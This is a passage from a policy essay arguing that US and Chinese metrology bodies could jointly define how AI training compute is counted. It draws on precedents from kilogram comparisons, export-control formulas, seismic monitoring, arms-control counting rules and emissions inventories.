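| Chinese Taipei (CMS/ITRI) | +14.7 | 37.7 |
| France (LNE) | +9.9 | 36.2 |
| Germany (PTB) | −7.8 | 12.1 |
| Japan (NMIJ) | −10.7 | 20.0 |
| Switzerland (METAS) | −40.4 | 53.7 |
| Türkiye (UME) | −25.2 | 36.1 |
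| United States (NIST) | −4.3 | 11.8 |

The American and Chinese kilograms differed by about 17 micrograms, or 17 parts in a billion, well within their combined uncertainty of 32 micrograms. Canada's result was just outside its own 95% range, but the ten results comfortably passed a test of overall consistency. The Bureau averaged the reference values from this comparison and two earlier ones. Under the resulting value, published in BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March* (2025), institutes must subtract 12 micrograms from any mass based on the old cylinder.

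In the same exercise, the results for the two weights NIM sent disagreed by 195 micrograms, several times the stated uncertainty. NIM rechecked its work and found no mistake. It agreed with the Bureau to leave the second weight out of the calculation, but the published report still gives the result and discusses possible causes. A compute comparison would also need a rule that excluded results are published, because the agreement would look better than it was if an institute could remove a bad result without disclosing it.

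Chinese Taipei took most of the properties of its silicon sphere from German measurements, so its result wasn't fully independent of Germany's. Similarly, if two institutes counted compute with the same software, their counts would agree even if the software was wrong.

### Rivals in the same system

Germany defeated France and annexed Alsace-Lorraine in 1871, four years before both countries signed the Metre Convention. Russia was a founding member, and the Soviet Union remained a member through the Cold War. China joined in 1977, before it had full diplomatic relations with the United States.

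The American and Chinese institutes are now in routine contact, at least through the Bureau. Both took part in the first kilogram comparison after the redefinition, in 2019. In March 2026 the International Committee had an American vice-president, James Olthoff, and a Chinese member, J. Qu, who chaired its task group on quantum technology.

Taiwan takes part under the name Chinese Taipei as an associate, a status the Conference created in 1999 for states and "economic entities" that aren't members. Its kilogram result appears in the same table as China's, but the rules excluded it from the reference value because only members' results count. This arrangement lets the Chinese and Taiwanese institutes both take part without settling Taiwan's political status.

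The record has limits as evidence. Russia had no member on the International Committee in March 2026, although its institute Rostest belonged to the Bureau's digital forum. A kilogram comparison also reveals little of strategic value, since the institutes already publish their methods. A training log can contain trade secrets, so the precedent is most relevant to open models.

### What a compute convention would need

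A compute convention would first need to define its quantity more precisely than "the compute used to train the model". A workable definition might be the number of multiplications and additions that the model's forward and backward passes require, from the first step of pre-training to the released version. It would count a multiply-and-add as two operations at any precision, include all rollouts and exclude recomputation. It would also need rules for synthetic data, inherited weights and the other disputed items.

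The reference method could be an itemised architecture-based count. It uses records that every developer has, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic. Institutes could check it against hardware-based estimates, taking utilisation from chip counters so that the two methods are independent.

Developers would also have to give an uncertainty. The European Commission accepts errors of up to 30%, but that margin doesn't show which part of an estimate is unreliable. Metrologists list each source of uncertainty and combine independent ones by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a hardware-based estimate has an uncertainty of 1% from chip-hours, 5% from clock speed and 20% from the share of cycles spent on useful arithmetic. The total is √(1² + 5² + 20²), or about 21%. Almost all of it comes from the last source, so better records of chip-hours would barely reduce the total.

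The stated uncertainty shouldn't include disputes over which compute to count. If a model's total is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP without rollouts and 10.6 × 10^24 FLOP with them, reporting (10.1 ± 0.5) × 10^24 FLOP would present a missing rule as measurement error. The developer should report both totals, or the standard should specify which one to report.

Finally, the convention would need reference cases, the equivalent of reference materials. A reference case is a training run with complete public records and a total that several institutes have agreed on. Developers could test their counting software on these cases before using it on their own models. A reported total would then be traceable if an outsider could follow it back to the logs, the software and the reference cases that the software had passed. The Nvidia training software that overcounted the compute for a mixture-of-experts model threefold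 would have failed such a test if one of the cases had used a similar design.

### A comparison exercise, step by step

Olmo 3 would be a good first case, because the Allen Institute for AI has published its code, data and detailed records of chip time. An exercise might go like this:

1. A pilot institute acceptable to both countries, or the Bureau itself, publishes the definition and a reporting form. The form has a separate line for each item, such as pre-training, rollouts and discarded branches.
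2. The pilot prepares two packages. The first lists the model's parameters and the tokens in each stage, already sorted into items. The second has only the raw logs, code and configuration files.
3. NIST, NIM and perhaps six other institutes calculate totals from the first package, without seeing one another's work. Each writes its own software and sends in a total and an uncertainty for every item.
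4. The institutes do the same with the second package, which they haven't seen until now. This time they must find the items themselves and decide where each one belongs.
5. Each institute also trains the same small model on its own chips. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which would take eight H100s about ten and a half hours at 40% utilisation. The institutes compare the calculated total with their chip counters and electricity meters.
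6. The pilot publishes every result under the institute's name, including any that an institute later withdraws.
7. A working group rewrites the parts of the definition that caused disagreement and repeats the exercise with a different model.

Differences in results on the first package come from arithmetic and software. Any extra spread on the second package comes from the wording of the rule or gaps in the records.

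Some of this would be easier than comparing kilograms, because everybody can work on an exact copy of a log at the same time, while a kilogram weight can gain or lose mass when it is shipped. The small training run would also show whether counters on Chinese and Nvidia chips give consistent results, which matters because each country may prefer its own hardware. A large gap between the results would point to padding, repeated work or a faulty counter.

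The reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 would be the hardest part of the second package. An institute that relied on chip-hours and an assumed utilisation would stand out because its total would be far too high. Agreement on Olmo 3 wouldn't prove that the convention works for the largest closed models, which are much bigger and may use unusual designs. Later rounds could include an invented log with a codistilled teacher, purchased data and several merged models.

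### Where measurement ends and accounting begins

Suppose NIST reports 10.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the invented model in the previous comparison of counting rules, and NIM reports 9.8 × 10^24, each with an uncertainty of 2%. The difference is 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP with a standard uncertainty of 0.29 × 10^24, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The itemised forms show that NIST counted all the rollouts, while NIM counted only those that the model trained on.

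The average of the two results is 10.2, which is wrong under either rule. Averaging would be sensible with kilograms, because both laboratories would be trying to measure the same mass and each would have some error. More precise instruments wouldn't help here either, because somebody has to decide which rollouts count.

A training compute total, like a figure in a company's accounts, depends on rules about what to count. In 2019 a new international accounting standard moved most leases onto balance sheets, and airlines' reported debts rose even though they hadn't borrowed more. A company's emissions total also depends on whether it includes emissions from suppliers.

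Metrology also involves conventions, as the vote on leap seconds shows. But every laboratory can still be wrong about the mass of a particular weight after metrologists have defined the kilogram, whereas if a rule excludes discarded branches from the count, there is no further fact about whether they belong to the model.

| Question | Kind of work | How to settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is this chip? | Measurement | Run the same calculation on the same chip |
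| How many operations did the chips execute? | Measurement | Test the counters on a calculation of known size |
| How much energy did the run use? | Measurement | Check the meters against a traceable standard |
| How many operations does the network require? | Calculation | Repeat the arithmetic from the code and token counts |
| Does a discarded branch belong to the model? | Accounting | Clarify or change the rule |
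| How much of a teacher's training belongs to its student? | Accounting | Clarify or change the rule |
| Did the developer list every run? | Auditing | Compare the log with chip-hours and invoices |

An institute can easily test a counter by running a calculation with a known number of operations. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows each takes 2 × 8,192³, or about 1.1 × 10^12, operations, so after a million such multiplications the counter should show about 1.1 × 10^18. The definition of an operation is a convention, but once the institutes agree on it, the number of operations in a calculation is definite.

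Energy has the longest history of traceable measurement, and it gives a rough check on a developer's reported compute. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. At that rate, a gigawatt-hour is enough for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If a developer reports much more compute than its chips' electricity use allows, the total is probably wrong. A much lower total isn't necessarily wrong, since chips also use power while they wait.

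NIST and NIM could test counters, meters and counting software. People with the authority to write and interpret rules, such as regulators or negotiators, need to make decisions about the boundary, and auditors with access to the developer's records need to check that a log is complete. A comparison exercise would still help the rule-writers, because the second package would show them which sentences competent readers interpret differently.

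### Current work on AI measurement

The Bureau's work on AI is recent and mostly about testing finished systems. According to the agenda in BIPM's *AI in a metrological context* (2026), speakers at a March 2026 workshop covered certification, test data and schemes for checking that AI systems meet requirements. One speaker came from the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations.

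The workshop belonged to the Bureau's Forum on Metrology and Digitalization, which advises the International Committee. Rourke (2026), in *Report from the CIPM Forum on Metrology and Digitalization (FORUM-MD)*, lists NIST, NIM and Rostest among the forum's members. The forum's task group on "safe and trustworthy AI" has drafted a white paper on AI regulations around the world. The minutes that mention the draft don't record whether it discusses compute thresholds, which several of those regulations use.

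In October 2026 the General Conference adopted a resolution on the digital transformation of metrology. The draft had encouraged the International Committee to advance "digital metrology for artificial intelligence (AI) and complex systems". That wording is broad enough to cover training compute, but none of these projects appears to deal with it.

Rourke's notes also record doubts from the March workshop. Panellists thought that big AI developers wouldn't take national institutes seriously, and that the institutes would do better to work with governments on regulation. Another speaker said that metrologists are appalled by the success rates of 10% or 50% that please AI developers.

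The doubt about developers is less serious for training compute than for AI testing in general. A first exercise on Olmo 3 would need no cooperation from the large companies, and regulators who enforce compute thresholds already need someone to check the count. The forum already includes the institutes that would have to take part, so it could propose a pilot study without creating a new organisation.

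## Counting rules that rivals have agreed before

Governments would have to negotiate the rules for counting compute. Rival governments have already agreed on similar rules for computer speed, seismic signals, nuclear warheads, greenhouse gases and plutonium. In some cases they agreed on the rules years before they agreed on any limit, and in others they negotiated both at once.

### Computer speed under export controls

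The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology whose export each member should control. The United States and Russia are members. China is not, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. Until 2006, American rules rated computers by a formula called composite theoretical performance (CTP), which works in three steps:

1. Find R, the number of operations a processor can do per second, for each length of number it handles.
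2. Multiply R by 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the length in bits. The highest result is the processor's theoretical performance, TP.
3. Add up the processors, with a discount for every one after the fastest: CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + … + CₙTPₙ.

Under the CTP weights, a 64-bit operation counts in full, a 32-bit one as two thirds and a 16-bit one as half. These weights fall between the two rules now used for AI. If a 16-bit operation counts as 1, a 4-bit operation counts as 0.75 under the CTP weights, 1 under the European Commission's guidelines and 0.25 under total processing performance, the current American metric for chips.

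The discount C is 0.75 for processors that share memory. For processors joined only by data links, it falls from 0.75 to 0.30 as their number grows, and slow links reduce it further. A cluster of 1,000 identical processors with fast links therefore counts as about 353 processors.

The Federal Register notice that replaced the CTP formula in 2006 gives several reasons for the change. The formula was hard to calculate. It overstated the scientific power of cheap personal-computer chips by as much as a factor of two, because those chips had gained fast short-number operations for multimedia. It also gave similar ratings to clusters of ordinary chips and to vector supercomputers, which process whole rows of numbers at once and which American officials considered more important for national security.

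The replacement, adjusted peak performance, is simpler:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, counting only additions and multiplications of at least 64 bits. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The members set the main limit at 0.75, so an ordinary cluster could reach 2.5 teraFLOP/s before it needed a licence, but a vector machine could reach only 0.83.

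People had proposed alternatives to CTP since 1999, from counting processors to including the speed of memory. All of them were hard to define or required manufacturers to disclose more trade secrets. American agencies studied the question in 2004, the United States proposed the new limit in April 2005, and the members agreed to the APP formula and the limit that December. Calculating APP requires only peak speeds and processor types, so manufacturers disclose very little.

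The weights were partly a policy choice. The American government wanted a formula that separated vector machines from ordinary clusters, and it called the 0.3 weight "a rough approximation" of their relative performance. It also considered that China had already built fast clusters from ordinary parts, which export controls could no longer stop.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement kept the APP formula and raised the limit as computers improved. The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented an increase agreed in 2009, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records another. American rules still used APP when the United States adopted the changes from the 2021 meeting, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *BIS Finalizes Wassenaar Implementation*.

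The APP formula is now poorly suited to AI. A chip that can't do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is at 16 or 8 bits. Leaving out shorter numbers corrected a distortion in 2005, but AI training now consists almost entirely of operations on them, so the United States needed a separate metric for AI chips.

The formula gave some 40 governments the same licensing threshold, which helped exporters and customs officers. It also survived bad relations between members, although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that Russia has sometimes obstructed updates to the lists and used information exchanges to gather intelligence. By late 2024 the United States and its allies were considering how to continue without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). The formula's more basic weakness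 as a model for a compute standard is that members used it to control sales to other countries and did not have to declare their own computers to rivals.

### Seismologists before the test ban

In July 1976, a disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to design a shared system for detecting underground nuclear tests, which no treaty banned at the time. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the idea to two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson. A 1973 meeting had convinced them that occasional discussions would produce nothing concrete and that experts needed a continuing group with a political mandate. Americans, Soviets and allies of both took part from the first mandate, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986.

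The group published its first design in 1978. Each country would routinely send a few readings, such as arrival time and amplitude, for every signal its stations detected. It would send the full recording, called a waveform, only when another participant asked for it. The Soviet Union was cautious about waveforms until 1986, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. That July, a year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, its ambassador proposed making much more use of them.

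| Test | Dates | Countries | Data sources | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | October–December 1984 | 37 | 75 seismic stations | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) |
| Second | April–June 1991 | 34 | 60 seismic stations | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington, Canberra |
| Third | 1995–2000 | More than 50 | More than 200 facilities, not all seismic | Arlington |

According to the version published by the Conference on Disarmament, the experts wrote their report on the 1984 test by consensus. Soviet and American members therefore had to agree on what had gone wrong.

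In the second test, four centres analysed data from the same network, which made it effectively a comparison exercise. Conference on Disarmament (1991) documents show that only about 40% of the events in the final lists appeared in all four centres' reports, and 60% appeared in at least three. More than half of the reported signals could not be linked to any event. The group concluded that the eventual system should have a single data centre. National institutes that counted compute from the same raw log might disagree about as badly on their first attempt.

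Most of the data came from natural earthquakes, so countries could practise together without revealing much about their weapons. They could practise counting compute in the same way, using open models such as Olmo 3. As of 1991, the group had also avoided the most sensitive question, which was how to tell an explosion from an earthquake. The later treaty leaves each government to judge for itself whether another has cheated.

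When negotiations on a full test ban began in 1994, the negotiators drew heavily on the group's work, and the United Nations adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Ringdal and colleagues credit a "window of political opportunity", which the experts hadn't created. But the experts had already tested a design, so the negotiators could finish in about two years.

The treaty still isn't in force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it haven't. The monitoring system works anyway. It detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, and 303 of its 337 planned facilities were certified by the time Ringdal and colleagues finished their book in 2021. In 2024, Brazil and Norway were developing a proposal for a similar expert group on nuclear disarmament, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*.

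The weak point of this precedent is that the group took eight years from its creation to run its first full test. AI developers can completely change their training methods in two or three years, whereas earthquakes stayed the same while the group worked.

### A threshold without an agreed measurement

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons before they had a common method for estimating an explosion's size from a distance.

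Seismologists estimated the yield of a nuclear test from the strength of its seismic waves. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the older, more stable rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued that analysts who ignored this difference had overestimated the size of Soviet tests and wrongly accused the Soviet Union of cheating.

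In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions on site. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how weapons scientists from both countries had met in Geneva the year before to plan it. The explosions were of similar size, but a Norwegian station recorded the American one at magnitude 5.1 and the Soviet one at 6.9. Because the scale is logarithmic, the amplitudes differed by a factor of about 60. The gap was unusually large at that station because the local geology focuses waves from Kazakhstan, but even a much smaller gap would have been enough to make a legal test look like a violation.

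The experiment and better seismic methods largely ended the dispute. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, write that renegotiating the treaty's verification rules from 1982 to 1990 changed attitudes to Soviet compliance. If the United States and China agreed on a compute threshold but not on how to count compute, they could have a similar dispute over a model that one side counts at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the other at 14.6 × 10^24.

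### Warheads and bombers

The START I treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 strategic nuclear warheads each. It assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. The American Trident D-5, for example, counted as eight warheads although most carried fewer (Pifer 2010, *New START*). By July 2009 the United States had more than 5,900 warheads under the treaty's rule but had deployed about 2,200.

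New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads and changed how they were counted. Missiles counted for the number of warheads they actually carried, which inspectors could check, but each nuclear bomber counted as one warhead. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2010), a base with 22 B-52 bombers would count as 22 weapons even if it stored hundreds.

The Federation calculated that the new rule reduced the American total from about 2,100 warheads to 1,650 before the United States removed any weapons. The United States then had to cut only 100 warheads to reach the limit. *The New START bomber count* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2010) concludes that neither side had to make substantial cuts.

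People often say that the two sides accepted the bomber rule because they needed a count that both could check. American officials said that they had wanted to count the actual weapons for bombers, but that Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* doubts this explanation, because the treaty could have counted every bomber as ten warheads without any inspection. Another reason, according to Pifer, is that neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so a count of actual loads would usually be zero. START I had also counted bombers leniently, because they are slower than missiles and their commanders can recall them.

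Ease of checking better explains New START's rule of counting every warhead on a long-range ballistic missile as nuclear, even a conventional one. Telling the two kinds apart would have required much more intrusive inspections. A compute convention could similarly count all rollouts, so that auditors wouldn't have to find out which ones the model learned from.

New START counts each bomber as one warhead. This overcounts if only weapons loaded on bombers are considered deployed, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that it undercounts if weapons stored at bomber bases are included. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Drops Below New START Warhead Limit For The First Time* puts Russia's official total at 1,648 warheads but estimates that about 1,590 are on its missiles.

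The United States and Russia negotiated New START in about a year, helped by two decades of experience with START I. They exchanged data on their forces, accepted inspections and could share flight data from up to five missile tests a year. Russia had resisted sharing flight data partly because it was testing two new missiles, while the United States was keeping old ones that Russia had already observed many times. AI developers could object to itemised compute logs for a similar reason, since a developer with new methods would reveal more than one with familiar methods.

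Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and stopped exchanging data, although it said it would still observe the treaty's limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, so the limits lasted about three years longer than the exchange of official totals.

### Greenhouse gases and whose emissions count

Governments that joined the United Nations climate convention of 1992 promised to report their greenhouse-gas emissions using comparable methods. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, published the first guidelines in 1995 and major revisions in 1996 and 2006.

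The basic calculation multiplies an activity by an emission factor, such as the tonnes of coal burned multiplied by the carbon dioxide emitted per tonne. Countries without their own measurements can use default factors. An architecture-based estimate of compute has the same form, with tokens as the activity and operations per token as the factor.

Governments add different greenhouse gases together by converting each to carbon dioxide according to its warming effect over 100 years. The factor for methane has risen from 21 in the 1990s to 28 now because the science improved, so a country that steadily emits 10 million tonnes of methane a year has gone from 210 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to 280 million. The factor would be above 80 over 20 years, and no experiment can determine which period to use. Weighting computing operations by their precision also depends partly on evidence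 and partly on choice.

Governments assign greenhouse gas emissions to the country where they occur. If a Chinese mill makes steel for an American buyer, the emissions count toward China's total, although critics argue that they should count toward the total of the country that uses the steel. Governments never agreed on how to divide emissions from international flights and shipping, so they report those emissions separately and leave them out of national totals.

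Wood is the closest parallel to synthetic data bought abroad. When a British power station burns American wood pellets, Britain reports no carbon dioxide from the chimney, because the guidelines already count the carbon as lost from the forest where the trees grew. This avoids double counting. But the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and so had no binding limit under it, which meant that the emissions from these pellets didn't count toward any country's binding limit, even though Britain had one.

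A similar rule for compute would count the compute used to generate text toward the supplier's total, not that of the developer who trains on it. For the hypothetical model used earlier to compare conventions, buying the text would lower the total under the European Commission's rules from 14.6 × 10^24 to 10.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the supplier might not be subject to any threshold. Climate negotiators had good reason to accept this kind of gap because they wanted national figures to add up to a world total. Compute totals don't need to add up in this way because a threshold applies to one model at a time, so two developers who buy the same dataset can both count the compute used to generate it.

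The Kyoto Protocol also shows how a limit can distort a count. It set emissions targets for industrialised countries in 1997, but the parties took four more years to agree how much credit each country would get for carbon absorbed by managed forests. By 2001 the United States had rejected the protocol, and the other parties needed Russia to ratify it. They raised Russia's maximum credit from 17.63 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year, which let Russia count more carbon without its forests absorbing any more.

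The inventories disclose a country's energy use, farming and industry in some detail. Rich and poor countries long had different duties, and China's first inventory, covering 1994, appeared in 2004. The Paris Agreement later asked nearly all countries to report every two years. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave both the climate convention and the Panel, but the methods remain in use elsewhere, including by companies and cities with no treaty duties.

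### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans its work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

The figures date from the 1970s, and critics have long called them too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and later designs need less. The agency has kept the figure, which allows for losses in manufacturing. Lowering it would require more frequent or more precise inspections in many countries. A compute threshold could become as hard to change once companies and regulators had built their procedures around it. An agreement should therefore include a date for reviewing the threshold.

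The significant quantity can also be much smaller than the error in measuring a plant's material. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals. Regulators checking whether a model reported at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP is above 10^25 would likewise need evidence besides the total, such as chip records and invoices.

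### Whether the count or the limit came first

| What governments counted | Timing of the count | How limits affected the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Computer speed (APP) | Agreed together with the limit | The weights favoured the machines that American officials wanted to stop controlling |
| Seismic events | First design 18 years before the test-ban treaty | Little visible effect on the detection methods |
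| Explosive yield | Joint experiment 14 years after the limit | Conversion errors led to accusations of cheating |
| Warheads | Agreed together with the limit | The bomber rule did much of the cutting |
| Greenhouse gases | Basic methods before binding limits, forest rules after | Russia obtained a larger forest credit |
| Plutonium | Used to plan inspections, not to limit stocks | The cost of inspection discourages a lower figure |

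Seismic monitoring and the basic greenhouse-gas methods are the best evidence that rivals can agree on how to count something before they agree to limit it. Politics affected both, because everyone knew which treaties the data might support, and the Soviet Union withheld seismic waveforms for a decade. But unlike every change in the bomber rule, a change in the method for locating earthquakes didn't give either side more weapons.

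These cases are well known, most of them because governments reached agreement. They show that agreement is possible, but not how often attempts fail. The two that came before binding limits also involved dozens of countries, and Swedes and Norwegians held the leading posts in the seismic group. A standard written by the United States and China alone would have no neutral chair.

It is too late to agree on rules for counting compute before any threshold exists. Companies already know which rules would put their models above the European or Californian threshold, and they will lobby accordingly. But the United States and China have no joint limit on training compute, so their negotiators could still agree on how to count rollouts, synthetic data and inherited weights before either government knows which rules would favour it. That will become obvious once someone proposes a limit.

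## The argument that rivals could do this at low risk

The case for writing a counting convention before any joint limit rests on five claims:

1. Writing the definitions reveals no secrets about anyone's models.
2. The work doesn't help either country build stronger models.
3. Both countries have a use for the convention now.
4. The convention stays useful if no treaty follows.
5. Technical bodies can write it before governments agree on limits.

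### What makes cooperation between rivals risky

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four ways that joint safety research could harm a country that takes part. It could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opening to do damage. They assess four areas of work against these risks.

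| Area | More powerful AI everywhere | Advantage to a rival | Leaks | Openings for damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if the parties check only claims they all know | Possible, for example about chips or data-centre security | Hidden backdoors in the checking tools |
| Protocols (written procedures and standards) | None on established topics | Minimal | None necessary on topics that aren't sensitive | No direct damage, though parties may bend a standard their way |
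| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Possible if someone repurposes the tools | Possible, but hard to hide | Possible, about existing national systems | Misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Mostly indirect | Possible, through techniques that draw out a model's full abilities | Likely for subjects such as cyberattacks | Possible if testers need access to the models |

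Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier places to start. A counting convention is a protocol, and checking whether a developer followed it is verification. They comment directly on training compute only once, saying that developing ways to attest to the amount used in a run "likely does not bear on frontier AI capabilities".

They don't propose that rivals write a counting convention together, and it isn't clear that anyone has proposed this in detail. The idea is an inference from their work. If rivals can safely write down what they both already know, and can safely study how to verify a compute figure, they should be able to agree on what the figure means.

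That inference is reasonable but limited. Bucknall and colleagues rely on examples and expert judgement, and they chose not to investigate the benefits of cooperating in each area. Their analysis therefore supports the claims about secrets and stronger models much better than the claims about usefulness.

### Does the work reveal secrets?

A convention for counting compute contains no data about any model. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum have already published their own conventions without teaching anyone how to train a model.

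Testing the rules on a real model can reveal information that is useful to the developer's competitors. Suppose a developer discloses a training total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and 7 million H100-hours. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have done 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so a competitor can work out that the developer achieved 32% utilisation. The competitor can also compare the total with the model's test scores to see how much ability the developer got from each operation. Developers treat training totals as trade secrets because they want to keep this efficiency private. Anthropic disclosed only that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26 FLOP, and it described even that as a competitive disadvantage.

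Negotiators can avoid this problem at first by using open models and invented logs. If they later want figures for closed models, they could borrow an idea from the Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues use as an analogy. Its members let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Developers could similarly report a band, such as 3 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, instead of a total. In the example above, the competitor would then know only that utilisation was between 12% and 40%. The counting rules would still matter, because the invented model's total was 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP under one convention and 14.6 × 10^24 under another, which would put it in different bands.

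The bargaining itself can also leak information, though less obviously. If a delegation fights hard to exempt discarded rollouts, the other side will guess that its developers discard a lot of them. Some people see this kind of leak as a reason to talk. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argue that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If they are right, the same talks would give Beijing some insight into American developers.

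The leak is probably small, and the parties can make it smaller. They could take the list of disputed items from published papers and require each delegation to give a position on every one, so that raising an item reveals nothing. They could also send metrologists, who don't know any company's training recipe. The delegations would still want to consult their companies, though, and their positions would reveal some of what the companies want.

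So the claim about secrets holds for the definitions but not for applying them to closed models, at least without some form of confidentiality.

### Does it help anyone build stronger models?

Knowing how many operations went into a model doesn't help a developer improve the next one. The best counterexample is utilisation, because a developer can also use the chip counters that measure it to find where time is being wasted. A developer who raised utilisation from 25% to 30% would do 20% more training on the same chips.

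Nvidia has already published the method for its own chips, but a joint trial on Chinese chips could be more sensitive because the American government is trying to limit China's access to computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again in mid-November 2026, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that China's own chips were probably many years behind. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, and Congress would want to know why it was helping to test Chinese chips when another part of the department wanted them to stay slow.

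This is a good reason to leave hardware trials out of the first round, even though they would be one of the more informative parts of a full comparison. The first round could still count compute from parameters and tokens, which requires no chips.

Bucknall and colleagues also worry that a rival could hide a backdoor in a jointly developed verification tool and then pretend to comply. For instance, a counting program could skip one type of layer. They propose developing such tools in the open and paying people who find faults. That should be enough for a program that multiplies parameters by tokens, because it is short and each institute can write its own version and compare the results.

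The claim about stronger models therefore holds, provided that the work stays on paper.

### Do both countries want it?

Some American and Chinese developers already need to count training compute, because a company that offers a large model in the EU has to know whether training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. But the two national governments have shown much less interest in counting. The White House's voluntary framework relies on capability, and China has no binding compute threshold.

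Official contacts on AI have grown quickly, though. Under President Biden there was one formal dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, and an agreement that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Contacts resumed in 2026:

- **May:** Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
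- **September:** Officials held the first of these talks as part of a round of trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington days later, the leaders set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.
- **November:** In Shenzhen they agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI.

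None of the published outcomes mentions training compute. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the White House fact sheet uses almost the same words. It is also unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

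The closest official statement came from Bessent on 10 November, when he said in prepared remarks that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (text in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Testing advanced models before release requires deciding which models are advanced. Officials could do this by counting compute, but they could also use test scores or simply name the companies.

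Unofficial meetings have come closer to the subject. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Western and Chinese scientists. At their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants called on governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability, but they didn't suggest figures for the thresholds or a way to count compute. A later meeting in Venice identified verification as an area for joint research.

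Experts outside government also tend to favour modest technical work over anything like a treaty. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, covers a discussion at the Brookings Institution in Washington that October. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said that arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they would need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment supported technical exchanges without binding limits, though his examples were about testing and containing models. Nobody in the article proposes common rules for counting compute, but such rules would fit Lewis's description of what is realistic and would eventually supply a little of the missing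 data.

China also has a particular reason to hesitate, because its officials might conclude that a common count would mainly help the United States enforce its export controls. Suppose a Chinese developer reported using 10^26 FLOP in a 100-day training run. At 35% utilisation, that implies about 33,000 chips as fast as an H100. American officials would ask where the chips came from, though this would not worry a developer with plenty of legal chips.

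Shared demand is the weakest part of the argument. Some companies and regulators would use a common convention, but neither national government has said it wants one. Supporters would have to create the demand, probably by attaching the convention to something the governments want, such as the exchange on testing.

### If no treaty follows

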